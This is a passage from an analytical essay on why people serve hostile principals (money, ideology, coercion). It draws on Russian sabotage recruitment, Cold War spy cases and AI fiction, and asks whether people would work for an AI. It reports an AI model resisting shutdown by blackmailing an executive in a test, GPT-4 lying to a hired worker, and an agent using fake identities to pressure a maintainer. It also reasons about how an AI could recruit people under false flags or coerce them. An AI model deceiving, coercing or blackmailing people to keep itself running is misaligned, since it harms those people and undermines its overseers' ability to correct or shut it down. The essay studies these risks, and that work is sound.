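According to ICCT, the handler starts a recruit with a simple task for very little money. If the recruit carries it out, the handler raises both the difficulty and the pay, in some cases as far as major arson or explosives. This resembles the older sequence in which an officer first asks for an office telephone directory, except that here the recruit may never meet the handler.

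The following table gives some reported prices. Those for the police vehicle and the mosque come from ICCT and the rest from RUSI.

| Task | Offer or payment |
|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars offered |
| Video of vandalism against a mosque in Britain | £100 offered |
| Installing a camera | $400 offered |
| Reconnaissance in Poland by a Canadian teenager | About $600 in Bitcoin paid |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered |
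| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used vehicle received |
| Serious offences such as murder | Up to $10,000 offered |

One workshop participant said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of the pay that recruits in western Europe are offered. Several said that people who had done the work often never received the promised money. Some convicted spies also wanted money and didn't get it. Saboteurs cannot sue for their fee, so a handler who wants a single job done needs only a believable promise.

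### How many of them knew

The clearest figure on how many helpers knew whom they served comes from the first GLOBSEC and ICCT report. According to Daly, in *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, more than half of the 131 perpetrators, so at least 66, knew exactly whom they were working for, and 23 held pro-Kremlin views. Even if all 23 sympathisers were among those who knew, at least 43 others, a third of the total, knew they were working for Russia and had no recorded sympathy for the Kremlin. Those 43 are the best evidence here that money can be enough when people know they are working for a hostile principal.

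Officials who deal with such cases tend to stress that recruits may not know whom they serve. A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. In Hvylya's *Crime as a Service*, a Dutch official named Ait Daoud says that recruits aren't told an offer comes from Russia or Iran, and may simply be asked whether they want to start a fire for 5,000 euros. ICCT reports that the young recruits often didn't know who the real client was, whereas all but one of the 26 believers did.

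The figure of more than half is probably too high for low-level agents in general. ICCT counts an incident once there is enough evidence to attribute it confidently to the Kremlin. A recruit who knows who they are working for can supply some of that evidence, but one who dealt only with an anonymous account can't. RUSI notes that prosecutors often charge such people only with the visible offence, such as arson or vandalism. Some people who unknowingly helped Russia are therefore probably recorded as ordinary arsonists.

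Some recruits were wrong about whom they were working for because their handlers had lied to them. ICCT found that after the 2024 British riots, a network of Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as far-right groups and offered payment for attacks on mosques and police vehicles. In another case, after their first arsonist failed, handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. Anyone who accepted may have wanted both the money and the attack, and would have thought they were serving their own cause.

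The RUSI participants also mentioned Ukrainians who did not understand the true nature of their tasks. A courier who believes that a parcel is harmless is much like the staff in *Avogadro Corp*, while an arsonist who doesn't ask who is paying is closer to Caleb Nichols in *Westworld*. Most of the recorded tasks were plainly criminal, so Caleb is the better match for this group as a whole.

### Bergersen's mistake about Taiwan

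The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst who worked on American arms sales to Taiwan, shows how a false flag works on an insider. Herbig codes his main motive as money. Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who befriended him, was working for an official of the People's Republic of China, but he was born in Taipei, held Taiwanese and American passports, and knew officials in Taiwan's defence ministry.

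Hourihan's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* sets out the FBI's evidence. At a dinner in Virginia in March 2007, Bergersen revealed classified information about American and Taiwanese communications security. He asked Kuo to share it with Taiwanese officials and to arrange a meeting with the ministry. In Las Vegas a month later, Bergersen asked whether Kuo had mentioned him to anyone "in your country", and Kuo said no. Earlier that day, Kuo had emailed the Chinese official a list of ten unclassified defence publications that Bergersen had brought him. Kuo and the official called such documents "books", used encryption, and sometimes communicated through Yu Xin Kang to avoid direct contact.

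Bergersen was wrong about which country he was helping, but he knew he was committing a crime. In July 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Defense Department Official Sentenced to 57 Months in Prison for Espionage* (2008), he gave Kuo a document and pointed out that he had cut off its title and every classification marking. Taipei Times (2008) reports that he begged Kuo the same month not to name him as the source, because he would go to jail. *Defendant Sentenced in Espionage Case* (2008) reports that he told the court he had believed he was helping Taiwan develop an air defence system and had not acted for financial gain. Prosecutors disputed his claim about financial gain.

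The recordings support the prosecutors' account. Bergersen was 51 and worried about his income after he left the government, and Kuo kept promising him a partnership that would pay $300,000 to $400,000 a year. Immediate cash seems to have mattered less to him. When his wife found a wad of notes that Kuo had given him, he told her it was gambling winnings, and she took half. Kuo offered to replace what she took, but Bergersen declined.

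Even if the promised job was enough to persuade Bergersen, Kuo may have had reasons to pretend he was helping Taiwan. Bergersen might have refused to help China at any price he was likely to be offered. The Taipei Times suggests a weaker explanation, that he may have persuaded himself the offence was less serious because an American ally would benefit. The false flag also made the bribe believable, because Kuo had taken steps to set up companies that would seek contracts connected with American arms sales to Taiwan, and such a company would want a specialist in those sales as a partner.

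Nobody can say what Bergersen would have done if he had known who the client really was, so his motive might be mixed, and he might not have acted without both the job and the belief that he was helping Taiwan. Money is still the better coding, because he keeps returning to the job in the recordings and there is little sign that he would have taken the risk for Taiwan alone. What he knew has to be recorded separately from his motive. He knew he was committing a crime, which the electrician in the earlier example did not, but both men were wrong about whom they were serving.

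A court could punish him without deciding what he believed about China. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose defence information to a person not entitled to receive it and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Kuo admitted conspiring to deliver such information to a foreign government and was sentenced to 188 months and ordered to forfeit $40,000, according to the Department of Justice's *New Orleans Man Sentenced to More Than 15 Years in Prison* (2008).

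### AI agents as employers

AI agents have begun to hire people, mostly for trivial work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early example from a test. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test, but the worker really did not know they were helping an AI, and the request looked lawful enough to code the worker's motive as wages.

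In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Project Vend*, its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude could ask employees of Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee, and they knew the requests came from Claude. It once claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blazer and tie, but it seems to have been confused, and its customers did not believe it.

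Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let AI agents book and pay people for tasks in the physical world. Reece Rogers, who offered himself for hire there for *Wired*, found that the work largely served to promote AI companies. The AI agent there acts as a handler, and the principal is the company that wants the publicity. A worker who knows that an AI sent the instructions may still not know who benefits from them.

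In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

These cases show that an AI agent can find and instruct a worker, and that some people will do small lawful jobs for one. That makes the wages in *Avogadro Corp* more believable. But nobody in these cases knowingly took money to help an AI against other people, so the cases are not evidence about Mosely's choice.

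### How much a hired stranger can do

Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and not very professional, and that his side usually catches them. Euronews reports that low-level agents commit minor sabotage for small sums and that their operators rarely use them again. If that is right, whoever relies on paid strangers can get little more from them than a painted wall or a burned car.

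Schuurman's article *Russia's low-level agents* contradicts the claim that low-level agents are rarely used again, calling them "quite frequently reused". More than a third of the 145 agents in his data took part in several operations, and more than a quarter operated in several countries. The true share of reused agents could be lower, because agents who do more jobs have more chances to be caught and so to enter the data. But it could also be higher, because police arrest some people after a first job who would otherwise have done a second.

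A person can take part in several operations without the work getting harder, for example by putting up posters in three cities. The escalation that ICCT found is better evidence of harder work, because it involves more serious tasks as well as more of them.

In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, Riehle (2026) goes further and argues against calling these agents disposable. Soviet services also recruited many untrained people, gave the successful ones harder tasks and more training, and accepted that others would fail. One of his examples is Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home, where he worked as a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and became a damaging Soviet agent.

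Shii shows that a low-level recruit can rise, but he is weak evidence for what money can do, because the Soviets recruited him in captivity and gave him ideological training. Riehle's modern example, Dylan Earl, is weak evidence for a similar reason. He led the group that burned a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine, and Riehle cites him as a low-level agent whom Russia used again, but ICCT places him among the believers, who approached Russian intelligence themselves. ICCT also reports that believers received relatively high pay, arguably because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Some of the largest jobs therefore went to people who knew they were working for Russia and agreed with it.

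Small tasks can still add up to a large operation. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania went off at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo companies and aviation authorities then tightened their procedures. RUSI reports that investigators from several countries looked into 15 people over the plot. According to ICCT, two attempted arson attacks in Lithuania that September involved a different pair of people for each attempt, a man sent to inspect the damage and an intermediary in Spain. The people who carry out such tasks don't have to do anything very difficult or know the whole plan, but someone has to plan the operation. In these cases, Russian officers and their intermediaries did.

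Access limits what a helper can do more than the size of the task does. A stranger from Telegram can photograph a military base from the road but can't read the documents inside it. To get documents like those, Kuo needed someone with a security clearance. With $50,000 from his Chinese handlers, he spent months using dinners, trips and promises to keep one analyst supplying documents.

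## Ideology and loyalty to another cause

Ana Belén Montes, a better-placed analyst than Bergersen, spied for Cuba for almost no money. She worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, from 1985 until her arrest in 2001, and became its top expert on Cuba. She gave the Cubans classified files and the identities of four people working undercover for the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Spy Gets 25 Years*, nobody alleged she received more than nominal expenses.

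The ideology category covers at least three motives. A person may believe in a doctrine, such as communism, and work for whichever state seems to advance it. They may be loyal to another country or people, whatever its government believes. Or they may be devoted to a leader and follow that leader through changes of doctrine. These motives often occur together, but asking what would have made the person stop can roughly separate them.

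In the American data, Herbig counts communists and people attached to a foreign state together under divided loyalties, and has no separate category for devotion to a leader. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, which summarises a newspaper report on Herbig's earlier study, does distinguish patriotic from ideological loyalty, and says that divided loyalty was the main motive in about half of cases since 1990. In her larger 2017 database the figure is 35 per cent and includes both kinds, so it doesn't show how many people acted on a doctrine.

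### Montes, the Myerses and Cuba

Montes's first concern was Nicaragua. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traces her anger to American policy in Central America, especially US support for the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. At the time, she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, where most students and professors shared her view.

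In the summer of 1984, a fellow student who was working for Cuban intelligence asked if she would meet some friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated from Spanish. She met a Cuban intelligence official over dinner in New York that December and agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. By March 1985 she was on a secret trip to Cuba. Her recruiters only had to give her a way to act on a belief she already held, starting with a request as harmless as translation.

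Montes told her debriefers that she was not a Communist, though she sympathised with the social and economic aims of both revolutions and admired Fidel Castro. Loyalty to a people, though not her own, best describes her motive. Her father came from Puerto Rico, and she was born on an American base in Germany. She may also have enjoyed the secret. On the day of her arrest, investigators found a line from *Henry V* in her cubicle, about a king who knows his enemies' plans "by interception which they dream not of". She later said it applied to her double life.

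Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department employee, and his wife Gwendolyn seem to have been more drawn to Castro himself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison* describes how a Cuban official gave a talk at the institute where Kendall taught, then invited him to Cuba in 1978. In his diary of the two-week trip, Kendall declared his affinity for Castro and the Cuban government. The official, an intelligence officer, visited the couple in South Dakota the next year and recruited them both.

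Kendall and Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for nearly 30 years. Kendall usually memorised information or took notes. When he did bring documents home, Gwendolyn, who never had a security clearance, prepared them. At least once, they passed material by exchanging shopping carts in a grocery store. A prosecutor quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Analyst sentenced for spying for Cuba* said they received medals from Cuban intelligence and flew to Cuba to visit Castro in 1995.

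Their loyalty outlasted Castro's presidency. In April 2009, more than a year after he stepped down, an FBI source posing as a Cuban officer approached them. They took the source for a real officer, and at their fourth meeting Kendall disclosed Top Secret information. The couple must have cared about the revolution as well as Castro himself.

### Why officers value and fear believers

Most CIA recruiters respect only the agents who serve out of belief, according to Burkett, and counterintelligence officers see such agents as a much greater threat than those who want money. An unpaid agent has no suspicious bank deposits, and a rival service can't win the agent over just by offering more money. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union for almost three decades without pay and was at one time a candidate to lead his service.

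Believers will also seek out the access that a recruiter needs. Neither Montes nor Kendall Myers had much to offer when the Cubans recruited them. Montes's work at the Department of Justice gave her access to only limited, mostly historical classified material, so she looked for a job that would give her more. She insisted that applying to the DIA was her own idea, but her lawyer said during plea negotiations that the Cubans had directed her there. Cuban intelligence told Myers to pursue a job at the State Department or the CIA. He received his Top Secret clearance in 1985, six years after his recruitment, which is longer than most people who want quick cash would wait.

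These cases are famous because they lasted, so they probably exaggerate how well believers do in general. Unpaid believers are also a minority. Of the 65 Americans in Herbig's data who were motivated at least partly by divided loyalties, only 24 were believers who did not seek payment. The others include people who were paid and people who were caught before they could pass anything.

Burkett asks whether zeal alone kept Montes and Philby going. Montes said the Cubans were "very good to me", thoughtful and sensitive to her needs. Cuban officers seem to have offered friendship, and in the Myerses' case medals and a meeting with Castro, to people who would have been insulted by a salary. In OnCuba News' *Heroes moles and villains on the case of Ana Belen Montes*, FBI agent Lapp recalls Montes saying that an offer of money would have offended her.

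All three described what they did as helping. Montes told the court in 2002 that she had obeyed her "conscience rather than the law" and felt morally obliged to help Cuba defend itself. The judge replied, "If you cannot love your country, at least you should do it no wrong." In a statement reported by NewsTalk Cleveland, Kendall Myers said that he and his wife had not acted out of anger at the United States and had never meant to hurt any individual American.

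Statements at a sentencing are poor evidence of motive, but these have some support. Kendall wrote his diary before the Cubans recruited him, when he had no crime to excuse. For Montes, the best evidence is the lack of payment, since she gave almost all of her account of her own conscience after her arrest. Axios' *U.S. releases top Cuba spy from prison after 20 years* (2023) reports that she received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023.

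### Fiction's believers

The Sect in D. F. Jones's novel *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) worships a computer that already rules the world. In the first book of the series, an American defence computer called Colossus links itself to its Soviet counterpart and takes control of both nuclear arsenals. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, Colossus predicts that its designer, Charles Forbin, will come "to respect and love me", as other humans will, and Forbin answers, "Never!" In the second book, set five years later, the Sect enforces Colossus's word and hunts for traitors, according to Hachette UK's *The Fall of Colossus* (2019). The conversion happens between the two books, so readers never see how the Sect's members came to believe.

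The Sect's members can be read as motivated by ideology, in the form of devotion to Colossus as a leader, but this classification is uncertain. Colossus has abolished war and poverty, which could win sincere followers. It also has a secret police and beheads people for acting against it, so everyone has a reason to look devout. The members are more like officials of a ruling party than spies, because Colossus is already in power.

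Colossus's enemies include a closer match for Montes. Forbin's wife Cleo and his colleague Edward Blake lead a secret group that wants to destroy the computer, and they accept help from a radio transmission from Mars. The instructions work, and only then do they learn that Colossus had been preparing to defend Earth against the Martians. Cleo and Blake fall outside the coding because the Martians are not an AI, but Mars recruits them the way Cuba recruited Montes, by using a cause they already had without needing them to believe in Mars itself.

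John Greer, in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), believes that an artificial intelligence should govern people because people govern themselves badly. He arranges for a surveillance system called Samaritan to go into operation, asks it for commands instead of giving it any, and eventually dies for it. His motive is ideological, since he holds this belief before Samaritan is running. In a flashback to 1973, Greer, then a British intelligence officer, discovers that his superior works for the KGB, kills him and leaves the service. The flashback shows how he lost his faith in governments, but not why he came to trust a machine decades later.

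Root, a hacker and contract killer in the same series, has the fullest backstory. As a girl she reports that a man has taken her friend, and an adult calls her a liar. She grows up thinking of people as bad code. When she learns of the Machine, the older surveillance system that Samaritan later tries to destroy, she sees it as close to a god and kidnaps its designer to free it. She is a walk-in, since she approaches the Machine before it approaches her. Her primary motive is devotion to a leader, though attachment becomes important once the Machine starts speaking to her. Much of her later work for it protects people, so only some of what she does makes her a collaborator.

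*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has the most believers and explains them least. The Entity, an AI that is taking over the world's nuclear weapons, has a doomsday cult whose members have infiltrated governments and armed forces and welcome the destruction it plans. One of them, aboard an American submarine, tries to kill the hero. The film does not show how any member came to join, so the coding rests on little more than the film's statement that they believe.

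All these characters believe in the AI itself, most of them before it asks them for anything. Montes, by contrast, first agreed to help Nicaragua, a cause that Cuba supported for its own reasons. Fiction about AI rarely shows a recruiter using a person's commitment to one cause to draw them into serving another.

### Would anyone do this for a real AI?

Real ideological recruits would arguably be rare, because divided loyalties usually rest on family, origin or an existing movement. An AI has no relatives, homeland or movement, so few people would put its interests above those of other humans.

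The American figures support the claim about origin. In Herbig's data, divided loyalties were a motive for 34 of the 50 naturalised citizens (68 per cent) and 31 of the 159 people born in the United States (19 per cent). Some of those 31 also had foreign ties. Ben-Ami Kadish, who spied for Israel, was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine. Herbig counts foreign relatives for each cohort as a whole, not separately for people with divided loyalties, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 31 had any.

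People can also spy for a foreign cause without having family or origins in the country. None of the three people who spied for Cuba came from a Cuban family. One of Montes's brothers and her sister worked for the FBI, and her sister, a translator, helped to break up a Cuban spy ring. But all three spies had an existing movement to support. By 1984 the Cuban revolution had a state, a famous leader and 25 years of foreign admirers.

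An AI may have a movement to draw on, because some people already argue in public that AI should succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would one day seek their own fortunes while we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, announced a talk in September 2023 by writing that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, thinks developers should aim to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. A 2022 statement of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, is more cautious, saying only that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

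Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015 to develop and worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it at the end of 2020 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it.

Such a view is an opinion about what would be good in the long run, and holding it doesn't make anyone disloyal or commit them to helping a particular AI deceive people today. Someone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to refuse an AI that lies and steals to gain power. Even in movements that foreign intelligence services recruited from heavily, few members became spies. The American Communist Party had roughly 75,000 members at its peak in the 1940s. In *Venona* (1999), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, based largely on decrypted cables. The cables are incomplete,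 but even if all 349 had been party members, they would have made up less than one in 200 of the party's peak membership.

There seems to be no reliable survey of how many people want AI to succeed humanity. The named advocates show only that the view exists and that some prominent people in the field hold it. A useful survey would have to separate people who expect succession from those who welcome it, and ask whether they would accept it against everyone else's wishes.

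Belief in an AI can also develop without a movement. Miles Klee's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025), in Rolling Stone, describes people who came to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that it had awakened or given them a sacred mission. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects online posts by users whose chatbots had taken on mystical personas and often talked about spirals. Some users published manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, or shared prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other chatbots.

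This is the best evidence against the argument, since these users needed no relative, homeland or earlier movement, and some of them did unpaid work for what they took to be the AI's cause. It is still weak evidence about espionage, because posting a manifesto takes far less commitment than stealing secrets for 16 years. Public posts also can't show how common the belief is, how much of it is really affection for a particular chatbot, or whether it would survive a request to betray an employer.

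The argument also assumes that a recruit would have to believe in the AI. An AI could instead pretend to be a human activist and appeal to nationalism, religion or opposition to a war. If such false flags count, the possible recruits include supporters of every existing cause. Recruiters for Russia have posed online as British far-right groups, and the FBI deceived the Myerses by posing as Cuban intelligence, although the couple had dealt with real Cuban officers for three decades.

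Keeping a believer for years would be harder. Montes travelled to Cuba for training and met her handlers for long Sunday lunches in Chinese restaurants, and the Myerses met Castro. An AI posing as a movement would have to explain why no one from the movement ever met the believer in person, or find a human to do it.

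## Coercion and blackmail

An AI that cannot produce a movement or a human friend can still make threats. Threats work on people who share none of its beliefs, and they require little of the AI if the victim gives in.

Coercion has four parts. The coercer threatens some harm, has the power to inflict it, can check whether the victim has complied, and can credibly promise not to inflict it if they have. The promise matters because someone who expects to suffer whatever they do has no reason to obey. The threat is weaker if any part is missing. The FSB officers who threatened the student Ivan with prison apparently could not check his reports, so he got away with giving them trivia.

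Threats also differ in whom they would hurt. Blackmail is a threat to reveal something, and its force depends on how a spouse, an employer or the police would react. A threat to relatives works even on people with nothing to hide, as long as the coercer can reach the relatives. A threat to the public works best on people who feel responsible for strangers, such as officials. Physical compulsion, such as a machine moving a person's limbs, differs from a threat because the victim makes no decision. Someone held at gunpoint can still refuse and risk being shot.

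### Six characters under threat

Among fictional characters who help an AI, the clearest blackmail victim is Ed Dillinger in *Tron* (1982), a software executive who built his career on video games he stole from another programmer. The Master Control Program, an AI that runs his company's network, wants to break into the Pentagon's computers. When Dillinger objects, it threatens to give a newspaper the file that proves the theft. Coercion is his main motive for complying, but he had benefited from the arrangement before the threat, because the program had been keeping the file from the programmer he stole from.

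In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a Pentagon intelligence computer called ARIIA telephones two strangers. Jerry Shaw, who works in a copy shop, comes home to find his flat full of weapons, and a voice warns him that the FBI is about to arrive. The voice threatens to derail a train carrying Rachel Holloman's young son. Coercion is the primary motive for both. At first they don't know that the voice belongs to a computer or what the errands are for, so they are unwitting helpers, although they know they are being forced.

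Holloman obeys the computer, ARIIA, until it tells her to kill Shaw, which she can't bring herself to do. ARIIA then seems to let her go, but it has arranged for her to attend a presidential speech wearing an explosive necklace. ARIIA's promise to her was worthless, but it influenced her while she believed it.

Eron Keen, the inventor in *Upgrade* (2018), is much harder to classify. He implants an AI chip called STEM in Grey Trace, a man left paralysed by an attack. Near the end, Keen reveals that he has long been taking orders from STEM and that it planned the attack to get itself a body. Viewers never learn whether STEM threatened him, or with what. The only evidence of coercion is Keen's own account, and he gives it when he has a reason to excuse himself, so his motive is coded as unknown. Trace has no motive to code once STEM starts moving his body against his will.

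In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the hacker Case can no longer work because former employers damaged his nervous system. A man called Armitage, acting for an AI named Wintermute, has the damage repaired and offers him money for a job. Only after the operation does Case learn that the surgeons also put slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries, and that he will get the antidote when the job is done. His primary motive is money, because the repair was a payment in kind that made him start, but he continues because of coercion.

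The table lists the parts of each threat. It includes Forbin, the designer of Colossus, whose situation is different enough to discuss separately below.

| Helper | Harm threatened | How the AI checks | Reason to expect the threat to end | Primary motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillinger | Exposure as a thief | Runs the network he works on | None | Coercion |
| Shaw | Arrest, later death | Phones and cameras | None | Coercion |
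| Holloman | Death of her son | Phones and cameras | A false promise of release | Coercion |
| Keen | Never shown | Never shown | None | Unknown |
| Case | Poisoning | Success or failure of the job | A promised antidote | Money |
| Forbin | Nuclear attack on cities | Cameras and microphones | None, but obedience keeps the peace | Coercion |

Most of these machines have ample power and can watch their victims closely, but few give a victim good reason to think that obeying will end the coercion. Even Case has only Armitage's promise of an antidote, and Armitage dies before the job is finished.

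### Why coercion nearly vanished from the American record

The number of coerced American spies fell from seven in Herbig's first cohort to two in each later one. Herbig attributes the fall to the loss of two kinds of leverage. One was the threat to harm relatives in Communist Eastern Europe, which lost its force when the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and the region's Communist governments collapsed. The other was the threat to reveal that someone was gay, which frightened fewer people as American law and society became more accepting.

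Coercers lost the power to carry out threats against relatives. They could still reveal that someone was gay, but doing so caused less damage than before. The American government had made exposure more dangerous by treating homosexuality for decades as a reason to refuse a security clearance, partly because it considered gay employees open to blackmail. Employees could therefore expect to lose their jobs if a foreign service exposed them. An executive order in 1995 ended refusals based on sexual orientation alone.

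Both explanations are plausible, but most of the decline in coercion came before the changes that supposedly caused it. Nobody who began spying in the 1980s did so mainly under coercion, although the Berlin Wall stood for almost the whole decade and Herbig herself places the disappearance of both pressures largely in the 1990s. Chance may account for some of the decline, since only five people in the first cohort were coded as spying mainly under coercion. The two changes better explain why coercion did not return after 1990 than why it first declined.

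Herbig thinks terrorist groups able to reach into the United States could conceivably coerce people by threatening violence. Affairs, debts and crimes can still ruin a career, and an AI with access to someone's messages might find them more easily than a foreign intelligence officer could.

### Would threats serve an AI better?

Burkett writes that people forced into espionage rarely make ideal agents. They are angry and resentful, and do just enough to escape punishment. A case officer has to meet them in a foreign country, where both may be breaking the law and the agent has more chances to double-cross or attack the officer. CIA training discourages coercion for these reasons.

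American police forces and the FBI regularly coerce informants by offering them a choice between cooperation and jail. Unlike a foreign intelligence officer, they can influence whether a prosecution goes ahead, so they can make a believable promise to drop the threat. Cherkashin could have blackmailed Ames over his first sale, but got far more by offering him protection.

Some of Burkett's reasons would apply less to an AI. It has no body for an angry agent to attack. Checking on people would also be much easier. A human officer might see an agent once a month, but an AI with access to phones, work accounts and cameras could follow many people continuously. A victim who contacted the police from a monitored phone might be detected before anyone replied.

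Surveillance is less help in judging the quality of the work. If an engineer says a three-day repair will take two weeks, an AI that could not do the repair itself may not be able to tell that this is false. Constant watching is also likely to make the victim more resentful. And the victim can still alert an employer or the authorities by talking to someone face to face, away from any devices.

The more victims a blackmailer has, the more likely it is that one of them will report the threat. Suppose each victim has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is about 40 per cent with ten victims and more than 99 per cent with 100. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the real rate may be low because victims who report blackmail must usually admit the secret they want to protect. But even a low rate would make large-scale coercion hard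 to hide. Discovery could also do more harm to an AI than to an intelligence service, because a service can lose an officer and carry on, whereas the people running an AI might switch it off.

An AI would also struggle to make a credible promise to stop. It can easily copy a compromising file, and the victim cannot verify that it has deleted every copy. Someone who has given in once therefore has reason to expect another demand, and may decide that confessing is better.

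All this makes coercion better suited to a single, quick act than to years of service. In *Eagle Eye*, Shaw and Holloman get their instructions minute by minute and have almost no time to think or ask anyone for advice. A victim told to open a door tonight has far less opportunity to do the job badly or arrange help than one who must send regular reports for several years.

### Obeying a power that already rules

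Forbin's situation in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the film of D. F. Jones's first Colossus novel, is not really comparable to a coerced spy's, because Colossus already controls nuclear weapons. When the governments cut its link to its Soviet counterpart, both machines launch missiles, and one missile destroys a Soviet town before the governments restore the link. From then on Forbin follows Colossus's orders under almost constant surveillance. He is a collaborator because he serves Colossus, not because he designed it.

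Before a takeover, a victim can report a threat to somebody stronger than the coercer. Forbin has nobody to report to, since his president is obeying the same machine. A ruler's promises are also easier to believe than a secret blackmailer's, because everyone can see what happens to those who obey and those who don't. Officials under military occupation are therefore a better comparison than victims of secret blackmail.

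Much of the research on such officials concerns France after its defeat in 1940, when Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy chose to cooperate with Germany. In *Collaborationism in France during World War II*, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann (1968) distinguished state collaboration, or dealing with the occupier on behalf of the French state, from collaborationism, or serving the Germans for personal ends or out of sympathy with Nazism. He called state collaboration involuntary if officials reluctantly accepted what they saw as necessity, and voluntary if they tried to exploit that necessity. Collaborationism could be servile, for personal survival or comfort, or ideological.

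*Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944* (Lemmes, 2008) uses a narrower definition of collaboration, which requires cooperation to be at least partly voluntary and to go beyond finding a way to live alongside the occupier. Forbin would barely count as a collaborator under this definition.

The Swiss historian Werner Rings classified people across occupied Europe by how far they identified with Nazi ideology. *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, an essay in the Jewish Political Studies Review, describes his four types:

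- Tactical collaborators pretended to cooperate while not wanting to help Germany at all. The essay puts the Danish government and many Jewish Councils in this group.
- Neutral collaborators adapted in order to survive, like the civil servants who stayed in their posts in Belgium and France.
- Conditional collaborators accepted part of the Nazi programme.
- Unconditional collaborators identified with it fully, as did some of the volunteers for the Waffen-SS.

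Forbin is a tactical collaborator. He persuades Colossus to allow him private nights with a colleague posing as his mistress, and uses them to plan how to disarm its missiles. Under Hoffmann's scheme, his cooperation is involuntary. His primary motive is coercion by a threat to the public.

According to the essay, no more than 2 per cent of people in occupied Europe supported unconditional collaboration, while the historian István Deák counts the vast majority as neutral. If people responded similarly to an AI, a shortage of willing helpers would be a serious obstacle before a takeover and a much smaller one afterwards. Fear would only partly explain the difference. German orders kept French and Dutch firms in business, and many people worked for the occupier because the alternative was unemployment or hunger. Under the rules used here, much of that work would count as motivated by wages.

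An occupier also needs senior officials to stay in their posts. Franck (1942), writing during the occupation, argued that collaboration would have been much harder, if not impossible, without the silent consent of the highest French officials. Many who stayed claimed they were preventing something worse. That may sometimes have been true, but staying also suited their interests. The judges of the Dutch Supreme Court accepted the dismissal of their Jewish president, L. E. Visser, without protest and kept their well-paid positions.

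Scholars disagree about whether such people could have refused. The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that not taking part is possible even under a dictatorship. The historian Richard Overy replies, in effect, that if ordinary people had so much power to say no, they would say it more often. In June 1940 Jean Moulin, a senior official in Chartres, refused to sign a German statement that falsely blamed French Senegalese troops for a massacre. The Germans imprisoned him, and he cut his own throat for fear of giving in, though he survived. His case gives some support to both views, because he was able to refuse but few people would accept such consequences. The Dutch judges would probably have risked much less by protesting than Moulin did, so the excuse of necessity is weaker for them.

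An official who stays on to prevent worse can also be drawn further into collaboration than he intended. Jacques Benoist-Méchin, a Vichy minister, distinguished working with the conqueror from working for him. As the war turned against Germany in 1943, it demanded more goods and forced labour, and the difference largely disappeared. Forbin is in a similar position, because each order he carries out to save lives today strengthens the machine he hopes to disarm.

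### Blackmail by AI models

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested whether AI models would blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced. According to VentureBeat's account of the simulation, Claude read a fictional company's emails and learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day and that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair. It wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive the details of the affair if he went ahead with the shutdown, and that the information would remain confidential if he cancelled the "5pm wipe".

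The researchers tested models from several companies in the same scenario. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models sent the threats even though they had written in their reasoning that doing so raised ethical questions.

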